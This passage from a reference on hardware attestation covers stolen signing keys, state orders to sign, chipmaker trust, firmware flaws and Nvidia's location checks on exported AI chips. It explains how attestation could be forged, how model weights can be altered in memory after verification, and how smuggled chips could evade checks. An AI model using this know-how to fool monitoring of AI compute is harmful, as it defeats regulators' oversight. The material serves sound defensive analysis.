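How the hackers got the key remains unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Such a dump is an unintended backup that lacks the protections around the original. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys as well.

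The first known break-in took place on 15 May 2023, but there may have been earlier ones, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June, using a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence and an alert that the department's staff had designed. Microsoft had not detected the forged tokens, and few if any other victims had paid for the log. After Microsoft disabled the key, forgeries were easy to recognise because nobody had a legitimate reason to use it.

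The Board concluded that better security would have prevented the intrusion. It recommends that cloud companies isolate their keys, replace them automatically and often, and limit how many customers each key covers. Where possible, they should also record every token they issue so that their systems can reject any others. DigiNotar's list of valid certificates used the same idea. The Board also wants companies to log all access to a key while it is active and keep the logs for at least two more years. For the 2016 key, which worked until June 2023, this would have meant keeping logs dating back to 2016 until at least 2025.

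### Old keys that still work

In early 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia and published them. The files included the means to sign software with two Nvidia certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that security researcher Bill Demirkapi warned that Windows would still accept drivers signed with them. A few hours later another researcher found malware with Nvidia signatures.

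Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate. According to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, certificates issued after 29 July 2015 need a timestamp to remain usable after they expire, but older ones do not. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* mentions an attack that used a malicious driver signed with a stolen Nvidia certificate.

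In 2022, thieves stole the private key for an Nvidia certificate that had expired in 2014. Nvidia had no reason to sign new software with the expired certificate, and if it had destroyed every copy of the key in 2014, the thieves could not have stolen it. Even an auditor who watches staff erase a key from an HSM cannot be certain that nobody has another copy.

Withdrawing a key can take a long time even when its owner knows about a leak. OpenAI gave users about a month to update their apps before it fully revoked each exposed certificate. It considered this safe because Apple had agreed to refuse new notarisations in the meantime. Nikon's revoked certificates still passed in validators that did not check their status.

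A key built into hardware may be almost impossible to withdraw. Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has permanently fused into the hardware. In April 2023 a ransomware group attacked the PC maker MSI and later published the stolen files, which included four private Boot Guard keys affecting 116 devices. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. A regulator that relies on keys fused into AI chips needs to know in advance which chips it would have to stop accepting if a key leaked.

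### Orders to sign

A government that wants a signature does not have to steal the key. It can order the key's owner to sign.

The best-known attempt to make a company sign software followed the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14 people. The FBI had an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but it did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. An iPhone accepts only system software signed by Apple, so the FBI could not remove this protection itself. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The order specified that the software should work only on that phone.

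Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their work, did not give judges this power, and that Congress should decide the matter. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It claimed that forcing it to write and sign code violated its right to free speech. More broadly, it worried that this first order would lead to many more, from other prosecutors and other countries.

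The government replied that it wanted help with one phone, under a judge's supervision, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. It also said in a court filing that it could have sought Apple's source code and signing key instead, but had not because it thought Apple would object to that even more.

The court never settled the question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and withdrew its request. In a separate New York case, another magistrate judge had ruled in February that the All Writs Act did not allow the government to make Apple unlock a phone.

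The American order was public, but Britain can make comparable demands in secret. British law forbids a company that receives such a notice from revealing it without permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The government demanded access to data and did not specifically ask for a signature. But Apple did not hold the keys to the most strongly protected backups, so it would have had to change its own system to comply. Apple stopped offering the strongest protection to new users in Britain that month. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new one, limited to British users.

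A government order to sign is harder to detect than a stolen key because the usual records look normal. Authorised employees use the key in the approved way, the hardware security module (HSM) logs an approved request, and the law may forbid everyone involved from talking about it. Replacing the key does not help, since the government can order the owner to sign with the new one. A verifier in another country therefore has to consider which governments can order the key's owner to sign, and whether the owner could refuse or at least tell anyone.

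### Whether a few keys are easier to audit

Defenders of cryptographic verification accept that keys can leak, but argue that a few guarded keys are easier to audit than thousands of employees. An auditor can inspect one secured room, check who has the smartcards and compare the HSM's log with the list of approved signatures. No auditor could do the same for everything a large company's staff tell a regulator.

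The cases give this argument some support. DigiNotar's test found forgeries nine days after the intruder made the first one, even though the test had been out of order. OpenAI could review every notarisation after the Axios attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that each security mechanism it recommended for identity systems was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, so these mechanisms are practical. Most of the failures were mundane, such as a missing log server or a key that nobody retired, and an auditor could have found them in advance.

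DigiNotar had hardware security modules and a secured room, but they did not stop the intruder or preserve the evidence. Microsoft had far more resources and still could not find out when or how its key was stolen. Auditing is easier only if the records exist and no one who can use the key can alter or delete them.

A company may also have many keys. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. They note that a small number is easier to protect, but that each leak then affects more devices. Microsoft's 2016 key is an extreme example because it could open essentially any account on the company's email service. A dishonest employee can usually falsify only the reports they handle, whereas someone with a copy of a key can sign any number of false reports until others stop accepting the key. A large staff also includes more people who might expose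 a fraud.

DigiNotar, Microsoft and OpenAI were all victims, so they had good reason to look for forgeries. An AI company that deliberately signs a false log for a regulator has no reason to look, and it may control the key, the HSM and the records that an auditor would examine. Splitting the key among several holders or publishing signatures in a transparency log can reduce how much the regulator must trust the company. At a minimum, the regulator needs its own copy of the HSM's log, sent as each signature is made, and some outside evidence of what the company should have been signing.

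## What only the chipmaker can vouch for

A regulator can ask an AI company for its HSM's log, but the keys that matter most in attestation originate in the chipmaker's factory, before the AI company buys the chips. According to the Trusted Computing Group, attestation depends on the vendor, here the chipmaker, endorsing each device's identity before shipping it. The regulator can check a chip's reports itself, but it has to take the chipmaker's word for the endorsement. It has to trust the chipmaker in much the same way about the chip's firmware, its circuits and any cryptographic algorithm built into them.

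### Keys made in the factory

A chipmaker can copy an identity key into each chip, or the chip can generate the key itself and release only the public half. Either way, factory equipment sends the public key to the maker's certificate authority, which certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Generating the key inside the chip stops factory staff from copying it, but someone with access to the certification system could still make a key pair on a laptop and submit the public half as if it came from a chip. The certificate would be genuine, and the laptop could then sign any report. If a contractor tests the chips and submits their public keys for certification, people who have never worked for the maker could do this too. An intruder used the certificate authority DigiNotar in much the same way.

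This kind of forgery would be harder to catch than one that uses a key stolen through a physical attack such as TEE.fail, because the forger can give each imaginary chip its own identifier instead of reusing a real chip's. A company could answer the regulator with 10,000 ordinary-looking identities while its 10,000 real chips train a forbidden model. The regulator could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips produced, but the chipmaker supplies both figures.

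Gloria Z calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, and sees one way to avoid trusting the maker, which is to use a physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF derives a key from accidental differences between chips. For example, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing variations make most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip and that the factory does not choose. The chip rebuilds its key from this pattern at each start, so it never has to store the key.

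The pattern is not perfectly repeatable. Suppose a key uses 256 cells, each with an independent 5% chance of settling the wrong way. The probability that all of them are right is:

0.95^256 ≈ 0.000002

A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip also stores correction data. The designers must ensure that these data do not reveal the key.

A PUF solves less of the problem than Gloria Z suggests. The verifier still needs to know which public keys belong to genuine chips, and only someone who was present when a chip first produced its key can confirm that. This is normally the maker, so certification is as vulnerable as it would be without a PUF. An inspector could ignore the maker's certificates and record the public keys when the chips arrive, but would still be assuming that each chip contains a PUF rather than a stored key that looks just as random.

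### Firmware the maker can change

Chips accept new firmware only if it carries the right signature. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore change what a chip does and, to some extent, what it reports.

Malicious firmware that loads first could not hide its own hash, but it could report false values for everything loaded after it. A verifier that keeps its own list of approved hashes would notice the changed hash. An honest update would also change the hash, however, and the verifier normally relies on the maker's reference values to tell the two apart. Refusing the update may leave a known flaw open, while accepting it means trusting the maker again, or whichever government can order the maker to sign, as the FBI tried to do with Apple.

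The chipmaker would have the same power over proposed systems for measuring AI training on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and a regulator could use them to enforce a limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

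An outsider can sometimes gain the chipmaker's power without stealing its key, as Google's security team did through an AMD microcode flaw disclosed in February 2025. Each microcode update contains a signature and the public key for checking it. To save space, the processor stores only a short fingerprint of AMD's public key and checks the update's key against it. AMD calculated the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a function that is safe for this purpose only if its own key stays secret, but several generations of AMD processors used an example key that NIST had published.

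Anyone who knows the AES-CMAC key can construct another public key with the same fingerprint. Google's team did so and signed an update with the matching private key, and the processor accepted it. As a harmless demonstration, they made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. Software that relied only on that instruction to generate keys or nonces would have produced predictable ones. The attack requires full control of the machine's software, which a data centre's operator has.

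Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers that December. The fix replaces the weak function with a secure one. AMD also supplied new firmware for its security processor, so that customers who use confidential virtual machines can confirm from the attestation report that a server has the fix. A regulator could then reject reports from servers without it. This check is not enough on EPYC Milan processors, because Shen and Qin's attack lets an operator forge a report with any version number.

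AMD handled the disclosure well, but the weakness had been in its products since the first Zen processors in 2017, and customers had no practical way to find it from the documentation.

The servers that house the chips also have privileged components. One is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such controllers' firmware and built nine working exploits. An attacker who controls one could install an old version of a chip's firmware that has known flaws but a genuine signature, unless the chip blocks older versions.

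### The October 2026 demonstrations

Research by the security firm Eclypsium brought the subject to a wider public when CNN reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) presents the work as a partnership between Eclypsium and Nvidia.

Researchers at Eclypsium altered an AI model's weights while it was running. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. It used Nvidia's platform but considers other makers' hardware vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

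Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), says that a component with enough privileges can change a model in memory after the usual checks have finished. Users then get answers from a different model, even though the file the verifier approved is still correct. Similarly, the measurement of WhatsApp's software missed configuration files that loaded afterward.

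These attacks need not involve the chipmaker. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker who controls those does not need a key from Nvidia. Eclypsium's research is therefore better evidence against checking a model only when it loads than against trusting chipmakers. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and AI infrastructure, though Geller reports that two independent hardware experts endorsed its findings.

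Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. That may well be right for a server in confidential mode, which is designed to keep the host out of protected memory. But those protections are the chipmakers' own circuits and firmware, so a regulator that accepts Nvidia's answer is relying more heavily on the chipmakers to keep the host out.

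### Circuits that differ from the design

An auditor can check a program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes, but no such test exists for a chip because its circuits are physical objects. Any description of the circuits produced by the chip would depend on those same circuits.

A modern chip passes through many hands after its designers finish. Software converts the design into logic gates and then into a layout of many layers. Specialists make the masks that carry the layout, a factory prints the layers onto silicon, and other companies may package and test the result. Nvidia and AMD do not run their own chip factories, so they too depend on other companies' honesty. Someone could alter the layout, the masks or the production process without changing the published design. Gloria Z describes fabrication as still quite opaque, even for chips with open designs.

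Inspecting a finished chip closely usually means removing its layers one at a time and photographing them, which destroys the chip. Inspectors then have to find a very small change in the photographs. Ansari describes a proposed security circuit that can check a digital licence with fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a malicious circuit of that size would account for one two-millionth of the chip's transistors. Researchers have also demonstrated changes that add no visible component and others that have no effect in normal tests, so inspection is unlikely to find them.

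NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* describes how researchers used AI tools to create hidden flaws that could leak data or give an attacker remote access. The flaws can be "undetectable", as the article calls them, only by particular methods of inspection. The more worrying finding is that AI tools make such flaws easier to add, so more people in the supply chain could do it.

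Sampling does not help much if a saboteur alters only a few chips. Suppose that ten of the regulator's 10,000 chips have a hidden change and the regulator destroys 300 at random. The chance that at least one altered chip is among them is about:

1 − 0.97^10 = 26%

This assumes that the inspection recognises every altered chip it sees. The surviving chips, which are the ones the company will use, remain uninspected.

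An honestly made chip can have physical weaknesses too. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. If the chip had hashed the weights before the flip, its attestation would still describe the undamaged model.

Osborne also warns about counterfeit chips in the supply chain. Factory keys help here, since a counterfeiter without a certified key cannot pass attestation. But they do not protect against a change made in the genuine factory, because the altered chip receives a genuine certificate.

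A company that wants to evade one rule is unlikely to tamper with chips during manufacture, because it would need accomplices in the supply chain long before the chips reached its data centre. A state with influence over a factory could plan that far ahead, but published experiments give little indication of whether any state has tampered with AI chips in this way.

### Algorithms fixed in silicon

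A regulator can usually respond to a weakened algorithm by requiring a software update, but it may not have that option if the algorithm is built into the chip.

The boot code that checks firmware signatures is often in read-only memory. If someone learns to forge those signatures, new firmware cannot repair the check, because the forger's firmware will pass it too. The chip's identity is also difficult to rescue. New firmware could create a key for a stronger algorithm, but the old identity key would have to vouch for it:

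old identity key → signs → new identity key

Once attackers can forge signatures from the old key, they can use them to introduce keys of their own. The maker has to switch to new keys before that happens, or someone has to visit each chip and confirm its new key in person. Archived attestations also lose their value unless someone recorded them beforehand in a way that does not depend on the broken algorithm.

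The licence-checking circuit that Ansari describes shows why designers might accept this risk. Each AI chip would contain about 10,000 copies, each of which would disable part of the chip unless it received a valid licence. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. Every copy checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, and reads the public key from memory that is permanently fixed at the factory. This makes the key very hard to tamper with, but it also means that if someone broke ECDSA or stole the licensing key, they could forge licences for every chip of that design, and no update could stop them.

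Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer would break ECDSA. A regulator that expected years of warning could plan to replace the chips gradually. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If replacement chips took as long and work began in December 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Changing only the signature circuit might be quicker, but the chips already in use would still need replacing.

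Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026 makes it harder to count on that warning, because the weaknesses came from mathematics and not from a quantum computer. Designers should now plan for the chance that an algorithm may weaken within a chip's working life. The statement exempts NIST's post-quantum standards, so makers could build those algorithms into new chips, preferably alongside a second algorithm based on different mathematics.

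The statement does not imply that anyone can forge an attestation today, since the weaknesses could affect encryption but not signatures. It also gives a regulator no grounds to reject a particular chip, because the two companies are withholding their methods and outsiders cannot work out which products are exposed. A regulator can still ask each maker which algorithms its chips use, which of them an update can replace, and whether the boot code can be changed.

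The secrecy also puts anyone who inspects Anthropic or OpenAI in an awkward position. If the weaknesses did affect the signatures in an attestation, the companies under inspection would know more than the inspector about how to forge the evidence. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings, but an inspector from another country would have to take their word for it. They also told the US government before the public, which might not reassure that inspector.

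### The makers' case

Chipmakers can reply that they have little reason to cheat. They sell chips around the world, and customers would leave if anyone proved that a maker had installed a back door. The benefit of helping one customer deceive a regulator is small next to that loss. A maker that knowingly certified chips that don't exist could also face lawsuits and prosecution.

The chipmaker's customers are another safeguard, because many of them compete with one another and some compete with the chipmaker. Google rents out servers with AMD processors and also designs its own chips. It has the expertise to find a flaw and nothing to gain from covering it up. It has helped to expose flaws in AMD and Intel products. Chipmakers also look for flaws themselves, as Nvidia did with the management controllers.

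AI may make this scrutiny more effective. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' models independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern computers. The flaw lets an attacker bypass Secure Boot. Human reviewers had missed it for 18 years, so a clean audit from the past now deserves less confidence, though future audits may deserve more.

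These arguments are strongest for mistakes in products that many customers use. A company that rents confidential servers wants to know whether an intruder can read its data, and it may pay experts to find out. But a false certificate for one data centre harms none of the maker's other customers, who might never see it. An outside auditor reviewing the firmware would also miss it unless they checked the certification records against the chips that left the factory.

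Reputation also does not protect a maker from theft. Microsoft had strong reasons to guard its 2016 signing key and still lost it. Liability has a related weakness, since a court would need evidence of who used the key, which the signature does not provide. A regulator that wants to rely on liability should therefore require makers to keep independent records of every certificate and firmware signature.

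A national regulator inspecting a domestic AI company can reasonably trust the makers because of their incentives, provided that someone checks those records. Trust is harder to establish in a treaty between rival states. Gloria Z does not think collusion or secret back doors are far-fetched when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and doubts that states would accept relying only on vendors based in one country. Competition between Nvidia and AMD would not reassure a Chinese inspector much, because the US government can give orders to both.

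## A chipmaker as verifier in location checks on exported AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by buying chips in one country and moving them to another. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that some of its overseas customers would have to use its software to verify where their chips are. The results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules. Nvidia therefore both vouches for the chips and supplies the software that checks them.

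### Measuring distance by response time

An operator can disguise an internet address or fake a satellite positioning signal, so the location a chip reports is weak evidence of where it is. A better method is to time the chip's replies to a reference server in a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its private key and returns.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time to travel each way:

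maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. An operator can hold back the reply or send it by a longer route, but the added delay only makes the chip look farther away. The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where it should be but on a congested network.

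The figure of 200 km assumes fibre all the way. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with microwave or satellite links could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 ms. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed. Suppose the reference server is in Singapore, nearly 2,000 km from China's Hainan island:

| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio | Does the reply rule out Hainan? |
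|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the operator uses fibre |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

Location checks are easy in Singapore but harder in Hanoi. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond, and signing alone could take longer. Designers can solve this by having the chip first give a quick answer based on secret bits it committed to beforehand, then sign a record of the whole exchange. The server times only the quick answer.

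The result holds only if the key has stayed in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it on a laptop next to the reference server and send the chip anywhere. The nonce must also be unpredictable, or the operator could have a chip in China sign replies in advance and store them on a computer in Singapore.

The verifier also relies on the reference server being where its owner says it is and reporting times accurately. If someone secretly moved the "Singapore" server to Shanghai, chips in Shanghai would pass the location check. Using servers run by different organisations would make such deception harder, but a verifier that uses only one operator's servers has to trust that operator.

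### From optional software to a requirement

American lawmakers were asking for location checks before Nvidia offered one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill on tracking exported chips. He told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts it interviewed agreed. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Foster (2025) proposed verifying location with trusted modules and cryptographic challenges.

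Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, presenting it mainly as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. Use was optional. APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* reports that the location feature used Nvidia's servers, showed which country a chip was in, and would come first to Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. The general release followed in May 2026.

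Cloud providers in Southeast Asia then had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, as many as would fill ten data centres of the size used in the earlier examples. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips had not moved.

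The announcement does not explain how the software works out a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays. If so, the calculation above applies to part of the check. A regulator would still need to know where the reference servers are, what delay counts as a pass, and how much weight the software gives to data that the operator could alter.

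### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia set the requirement itself and could change it, but Congress is close to making some kind of check compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills.

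*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the plan. The Chip Security Act had not become law as of 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Even then, the law might not lead to location checks by response time. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose signals from the chip, inspections or company attestations. In this bill, an attestation is a company's statement and need not involve a signature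 from a chip.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company expecting an inspection could move incriminating equipment beforehand or borrow chips to replace missing ones.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately taken a different view. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

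Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He wants the bill to pass, he said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks later, it made location software compulsory for a class of customers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking is infeasible.

The word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia's announcement reports no trials against customers who want to cheat. Software can locate the chips of 100,000 cooperative customers and still fail against one who tries to evade it. MIT Technology Review considered location signals the hardest of the bill's options to circumvent. It also cited a September publication from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that found them the most cost-effective.

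### Backdoors and kill switches

China's government accused Nvidia of tracking chips months before Nvidia announced its software. In the summer of 2025, the country's cyber regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had claimed Nvidia's chips have location tracking and that the technology can be shut down remotely.

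Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", meaning ways to disable a device remotely and hidden ways into a system. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), it was also answering American commentators and policymakers who wanted kill switches in exported chips. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that no secret backdoor is good.

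The accusation named no circuit or code that outsiders could check. Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify, because finished chips are hard to inspect. Fleet Intelligence does not settle the matter. It is not a backdoor, since customers know they are running it, and a tool that locates a chip need not be able to switch it off. But a Chinese official could fairly point out that Nvidia now promotes location tracking and could later add other functions through its signed firmware updates.

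The distinction between tracking and disabling would matter less under Foster's proposals. A smuggler's simplest response to a location check is to stop the chip from answering, and the check cannot bring the chip back. Foster's earlier plan was therefore to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. He said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, requiring an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect.

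Requiring chips to have a licence would discourage smugglers from leaving location checks unanswered, because a chip that never asked for a licence would be useless. It would also create most of the danger that Nvidia described. The licence issuer, or a government that gives it orders, could disable every chip that depends on the licences. Foreign customers who don't intend to smuggle chips would have reason to worry, since a dispute with Washington could stop their data centres.

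Beijing also objects to the legislation on broader grounds. In July 2026, when senators moved to add the three bills to the defence package, it denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The November 2026 reports that connected Nvidia with Chinese spying do not concern backdoors in chips. *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* (Prickett, 2026) describes questions about the company's compliance with export rules and about an affair between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy. The woman had run Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling advanced GPUs to China. The allegations are unproven, and Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Huang resigned on 12 November and was back in his post by the end of the month.

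If the allegations were true, they would be relevant to whether Nvidia can be relied on to police its own exports, but they would not make it more likely that an H20 contains a hidden switch.

### Nvidia's place in the check

Putting the six questions from the start of this reference to Fleet Intelligence gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | A particular GPU was in a permitted place when it replied |
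| Who made the key, and who can use it? | Nvidia's factory process created it, and anyone who extracted it could use it |
| Who vouches for it? | Nvidia, which certifies the key and supplies the software |
| Who has physical access? | The cloud provider, which is the company under suspicion |
| Who would notice a failure? | The provider or Nvidia, and BIS if it audits |
| What lies outside the claim? | Chips without the software, chips that do not answer, and the people who use a chip remotely |

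Location checks leave a large gap because they do not detect remote use. If a Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, it does not need to smuggle one out, and the rented GPU would pass every location check. The Commerce Department has separate rules for this, in force since 19 November. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying them. Enforcing that rule requires evidence about customers, such as contracts and payments. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) notes that the rule particularly affects Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

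Missing replies are a problem even when a provider has installed the software. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs and 1% are usually offline for repairs. It could sell 50 to a smuggler and list them among the 100 broken ones. The software would show the usual number of missing replies, and only someone who visited the building and matched the serial numbers would discover the sale. Nvidia's employees could do this on site visits, but then the regulator would rely on them as well as on Nvidia's software.

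Nvidia is well placed to run location checks. It knows its chips better than anyone, already has the certificates and sales records, and gives the software away. BIS would need years and Nvidia's help to build an equivalent. Nvidia also has reasons to take the job seriously, since it could face penalties for breaking export rules, and a credible check might persuade Congress to leave more of its markets open.

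But Nvidia sells the chips whose movements it is checking. It has already been paid by the time a customer passes a chip to a smuggler, and evidence of widespread smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on its sales. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Nvidia's public statements on smuggling have been consistent with that interest. In 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Fortune quotes his argument that a system weighing nearly two tons can't be carried off in a backpack. In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and called the known diversion "insignificant". At a Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Faisal, Huang acknowledged that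 smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Nvidia set up a board committee for national security and export controls in November, and it is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. The committee and the officer may well catch employees who ignore suspicious orders. But they work for Nvidia or sit on its board, so they give BIS no independent view of the location check results.

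If Nvidia reports that 500 of a customer's GPUs have disappeared, BIS can therefore give the report considerable weight, because Nvidia gains little by inventing a loss. BIS should have less confidence in a report that every GPU is in place until someone outside the company has timed the replies or counted the machines.

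## Ways to divide or reduce the trust

Nvidia's location checks depend on one company to certify the keys, sign the software and report the results. Engineers have proposed several ways to reduce this dependence. The simplest proposals make a key holder's actions public. Others require several parties to sign together, take the power to approve software away from the chipmaker, or add security hardware that the chipmaker did not design. The more ambitious ones need new hardware and years of work.

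### Publishing what a key signs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. Verifiers accept a signed item only if it comes with proof that it is on the list. Someone who steals the signing key can still sign a forgery, but must publish it on the list before verifiers will accept it, and the key's owner can then see it.

The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. For four entries a, b, c and d:

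root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

To prove that a is in the log, the operator supplies H(b) and the combined hash of c and d, and the verifier recomputes the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20. If the operator changes an old entry, the log no longer matches the roots that other people have saved.

After the DigiNotar break-in, Google's engineers began Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Chrome now rejects new certificates that lack evidence of logging. Under that rule, the intruder would have had to publish the false google.com certificate before using it against Chrome users.

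A chipmaker could log every device certificate and firmware signature in the same way. A regulator counting certificates would then not have to trust the chipmaker's total. If a government secretly ordered the chipmaker to sign special firmware, that signature would also appear in the log, although there might be nobody free to explain it. Running a log costs little, but chipmakers may object that it reveals their sales figures.

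Somebody still has to watch the log and recognise suspicious entries. The operator could show a regulator one version of the log and everyone else another, so independent organisations need to compare the roots they receive. A log, like a commitment, also does not show whether an entry is true.

Outsiders can judge logged software more easily if they can confirm what it contains. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file as the developer, and therefore the same hash. Ordinary builds often differ because they include details such as the time of compilation, and removing every difference takes effort. Independent rebuilding would expose tampering with the developer's build system. The verifier must then trust the people who review the source code and the compiler, the program that translates the code. A compromised compiler could add the same back door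 to everyone's copy.

### Requiring several signatures

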